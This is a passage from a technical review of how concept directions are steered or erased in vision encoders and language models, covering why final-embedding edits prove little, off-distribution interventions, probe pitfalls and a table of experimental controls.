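Emb-Lens, one of the methods that de Senneville and colleagues compared, reads concepts from image tokens but is very poor at steering.

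An edit can also improve a model's answers without making it use the picture. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object was above or below another. It was right 59% of the time, although a linear classifier could read the answer from its activations with 94% accuracy. Amplifying that signal inside the language model raised accuracy to 79%. But when they replaced every photograph with a plain grey image, the edit still added 19 points, compared with 21 for the real photographs. The model mostly answers "above" regardless of the image, and the edit had acted on that bias.

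Some results did depend on the photograph. When a grey image replaced it, accuracy on left and right fell from 82% to 49%.

Testing whether an encoder uses a concept requires removing information about that concept while the encoder processes ordinary images. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) does this in vision encoders by replacing the hidden states from which a classifier can read the concept with the average hidden state of the dataset, at an early, a middle and a late layer. It then makes the same replacement at random positions and compares the losses in accuracy, to control for the harm that any replacement would do. A larger loss at the chosen positions is evidence that the encoder uses the concept, but an equal loss is harder to interpret, because the encoder may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

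### Why success at the final embedding proves little

As shown earlier, adding $\alpha v$ to the final embedding $h$ changes the score of a class with text vector $w_j$ by $\alpha\, w_j \cdot v$. Suppose the experimenter steers towards class $k$ by adding that class's own text vector, $v = w_k$. Class $k$ then gains $\alpha$ and every other class gains less, so $k$ wins as soon as, for every other class $j$,

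$$\alpha > \frac{h \cdot (w_j - w_k)}{1 - w_j \cdot w_k}$$

The edit works equally well wherever $h$ came from, even if $h$ is the output of an untrained encoder or a list of random numbers. If the image has the average SigLIP cosines given earlier (0.097 for the correct class and −0.032 for a wrong one) and the two text vectors have a cosine of 0.8, any strength above about 0.65 puts the wrong class ahead of the correct one.

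A direction learned from images is only slightly more informative. Let $m_+$ be the average embedding of images of class $k$ and $m_-$ that of other images. Steering along the difference of means raises the lead of $k$ over $j$ in proportion to

$$(w_k - w_j) \cdot (m_+ - m_-)$$

This is the average lead of $k$ over $j$ on pictures of $k$, minus its average lead on the other pictures. It is positive whenever zero-shot classification works on average, which we can check without steering.

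Erasure has a similar problem. Projecting out $w_k$ sets the score of class $k$ to zero on every image by construction, but the label may not change. In the SigLIP example, the correct class's score falls from 0.097 to 0, and the wrong class's score falls from −0.032 to −0.032 − 0.8 × 0.097, or about −0.11, so the correct class still has the higher score.

Zaigrajew and colleagues built SwordBench on final embeddings because they wanted to compare directions, not to find out where in a network a concept sits. Editing at the end removes the choice of layer and token. It also avoids the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an edit to an earlier one. This is a good reason to use final embeddings for ranking sixteen methods, since no method can win through a lucky choice of layer. The algebra above also does not determine the results on their main measures, since nothing guarantees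 that erasing one direction will restore the labels of watermarked photographs or leave clean ones unaffected.

Steering the final embedding can't show whether the encoder uses the direction, because the encoder has already finished its work and only the classifier that follows can use it. SwordBench avoids the encoder's compensation for an edit, but that compensation is part of how an encoder behaves. Editing SigLIP's patch tokens just before the pooling head would be a reasonable compromise, because the edit would then have to pass through one attention step and an MLP.

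### Edits inside the network can leave its normal range

Steering at earlier layers is not guaranteed to succeed. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a classifier that identified concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering worked at layers where applying the model's output matrix to the activations already gave the right word. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five language models, how well the output matrix did this predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. This resembles the algebra for the final embedding, in that steering works when the direction points at the target's output vector.

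A steering edit may produce activations that no image would. Suppose a coordinate $x$ lies between −1 and 1 for every photograph, and a later unit computes $\max(0, x - 5)$ and raises the image's score for the word "dragon". No photograph activates this unit, but adding 10 to $x$ does, and the score for "dragon" rises. The edit changes the output even though the encoder never uses $x$ this way on ordinary images.

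An intervention can activate a hidden pathway that produces the result the experimenter hoped for. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such cases pernicious in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They examined three common kinds of intervention, including mean differences and sparse autoencoders, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some published experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. Leaving the natural distribution isn't always harmful, though. If an intervention adds an unnatural part $u$ to an activation $h$, and the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$ for which $Wu = 0$, then $W(h + u) = Wh$ and nothing downstream changes.

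One remedy is to steer along a curved surface fitted to natural activations, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does. Another is to steer in a straight line and check where the activation ends up.

### Directed change and collapse in gorilla photographs

In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a DINOv3 encoder trained to recognise individual gorillas. They used logistic regression to find a direction for sex, which reached an AUC of up to 0.91 on held-out gorillas. They added the direction to every token at one layer, ran the remaining layers and looked up the five most similar photographs of other gorillas. They counted a success when the best match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex.

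A degraded embedding could also produce such a switch. The test for degradation used the distance from each unsteered embedding in the collection to its nearest neighbour, with the 99th percentile of these distances as the limit. A steered embedding counted as degraded if it was farther than this limit from the embedding of every photograph in the collection. About 1% of unsteered embeddings would also fail this test.

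At a strength of 16, 24% of the photographs switched sex and fewer than 1% were degraded. Random directions switched fewer than 4%. The degraded share was rising at 32, and almost every embedding was degraded at 64, so the larger effects there mean little.

The age direction was almost as readable, with an AUC of 0.89, but it changed the matches substantially only at strengths where many embeddings had already degraded. Without the distance check, the two directions would have looked much more alike.

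Nolting and colleagues conclude that the model uses the sex direction. The low rate of damage makes this plausible, but their edit adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Erasing the direction from ordinary photographs would show more directly how much matching depends on it. It is also unclear whether the direction is specific to sex, because in pictures of females nursing, the infant often contributed to the prediction "female". The distance check covers only the final embedding, so an edit could pass it despite causing abnormal activations in the middle layers.

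### Warnings from language models

Researchers have shown the following problems only in language models, but most of the reasoning applies to image encoders as well.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, such as responding with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. Anyone who tested this vector at only one strength would mislabel it. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

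One objection is that Hewitt optimised these vectors to misbehave, whereas a difference of means comes from natural activations. Hewitt sees no reason to call an average of activations more natural, and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes linearity, but it doesn't show that ordinary steering vectors often behave like this. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

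In an image encoder's final embedding, a mild version of the problem needs no nonlinearity. Suppose three classes start with scores of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, and their text vectors have cosines of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with the steering direction. Before rescaling, the scores at strength $\alpha$ are

$$0.30, \qquad 0.25 + 0.1\alpha, \qquad 0.10 + 0.2\alpha$$

The first class wins below 0.5, the second between 0.5 and 1.5, and the third above that. One direction has produced three labels.

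The result of comparing two edits can depend on how their strengths are matched. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved dictionary features between sentences with singular and plural subjects to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". They calculated the features' coefficients in two ways and rescaled the second edit to match the strength of the first. On 304 new inputs for Llama, the first edit caused 175 switches. The second missed 11 of those switches when they matched the total length of the edits, but none when they matched how much each edit changed the model's whole output.

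Matching the output isn't always best. On 24 sentences about grammatical gender, matching the edit's length separately at each word position gave the closest agreement. Matching the output also relies on the same outputs that the test scores, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic. On SigLIP, an experimenter could report both the length of the edit at the patch tokens and how far the final embedding moved.

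Researchers can also choose the wrong feature to edit. They often pick features whose activity tracks a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example, selected afterwards, in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Across all removals that had an effect, a linear probe correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for predictions from the model's gradient.

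They also prove that better statistics can't close this gap in general. Let $F(x)$ be the output for activation $x$, let $x_1$ be one observed activation, and let $\zeta$ be perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. The functions

$$F(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

agree on everything observed, but they respond differently to an edit with a component along $\zeta$. No score based on observation alone can tell them apart. In the base SigLIP, the patch tokens of one image contain 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, so a thousand images leave most directions unobserved. The gradient supplies the missing information for small edits. At the final embedding it is simply the text vector.

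*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took features' activity into account when selecting those related to a truth probe. Editing the selected features flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for the features closest to the probe's direction.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces part of the problem to probes fitted without a penalty on large weights. If coordinates are uncorrelated, such a probe gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the concept divided by its own variance. A coordinate that the network uses might have a covariance of 0.8 and a variance of 1, for a weight of 0.8. An unused coordinate with an accidental covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, so the probe's direction points almost entirely along the unused coordinate. Adding a penalty of 0.1 to each variance changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.01.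 The paper recommends choosing the penalty by how well the resulting direction works in an intervention.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested specificity more directly by breaking steering vectors for 950 concepts into dictionary features of Gemma-2-2B. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. This may be partly because the features' names are often unreliable.

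### Controls for a sound test

Each of these errors has a control that would reveal it.

| Control | What to do | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Repeat the edit along many random directions | Any disturbance this large would have changed the output |
| Shuffled labels | Mix up the concept labels and find the direction again | The method finds a convincing direction in noise |
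| A range of strengths | Report successes and degraded embeddings at each strength | The effect appears only after collapse, or the direction's meaning changes with strength |
| Off-target classes | Record the scores of all other classes | The direction is too broad, or the edit harms other concepts |
| Counterfactual pairs | Compare the edited image with its twin that lacks the concept | The direction follows something that merely accompanies the concept |
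| Held-out classes | Find the direction on some classes and test it on others | The direction works only for the subjects it came from |
| Several seeds | Repeat with new samples and newly trained dictionaries | The result is an accident of one run |
| Blank or mismatched images | Repeat the edit without the right picture | The improvement doesn't depend on what the picture shows |

Random directions are a fair control for addition but a weak one for erasure. In 768 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/768 of a vector's squared length, so erasing it changes almost nothing and any real concept looks important by comparison. Ding therefore also edited directions that carry as much natural variation as the viewing-direction plane. Shuffled labels also help, because the difference of means they produce is random but tends towards the axes along which the embeddings vary most.

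Shuffling the labels also shows what score to expect by chance. In Liao and colleagues' test of above and below, a classifier trained on shuffled labels reached 63%, so the 94% reached with the real labels is closer to chance than it looks. When there are few classes, a random edit can also produce the intended label by chance.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds a useful requirement for language models. Steering along the target concept's direction must raise the target's lead over a control concept, steering along the control's direction must reverse that lead, and random directions must do neither. The paper also expresses steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, which makes different models easier to compare. At SigLIP's final embedding, text vectors would meet the first two conditions by construction, so the requirement is informative only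 for edits earlier in the encoder.

Testing off-target classes can show that steering affects other concepts, but it can't prove that steering affects only the target, because no list of other concepts is complete. Counterfactual pairs, which are images meant to differ only in the target concept, narrow down what else steering might change. However, these pairs are exact only for artificial concepts such as watermarks. Making a pair for blond hair requires an image editor, which may also change the lighting or the face.

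The choice of data to hold out depends on what might be misleading the method. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot models, deliberately changes relevant factors in the inputs and tests a probe on them without retraining it, since success on familiar data may reflect only a correlation. Nolting and colleagues had this problem in a study of 13 captive polar bears. Two of the zoos had only females, so a classifier could predict sex from the enclosure. Holding out one bear at a time didn't prevent this, because other bears from the same zoo stayed in the training set. Holding out a whole zoo prevented it and gave a perfect AUC of 1.0, but the test set had only two bears.

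Repeating a test with new seeds matters most for sparse autoencoders. On SigLIP, only about two in five removals had nearly the same effect in another run.
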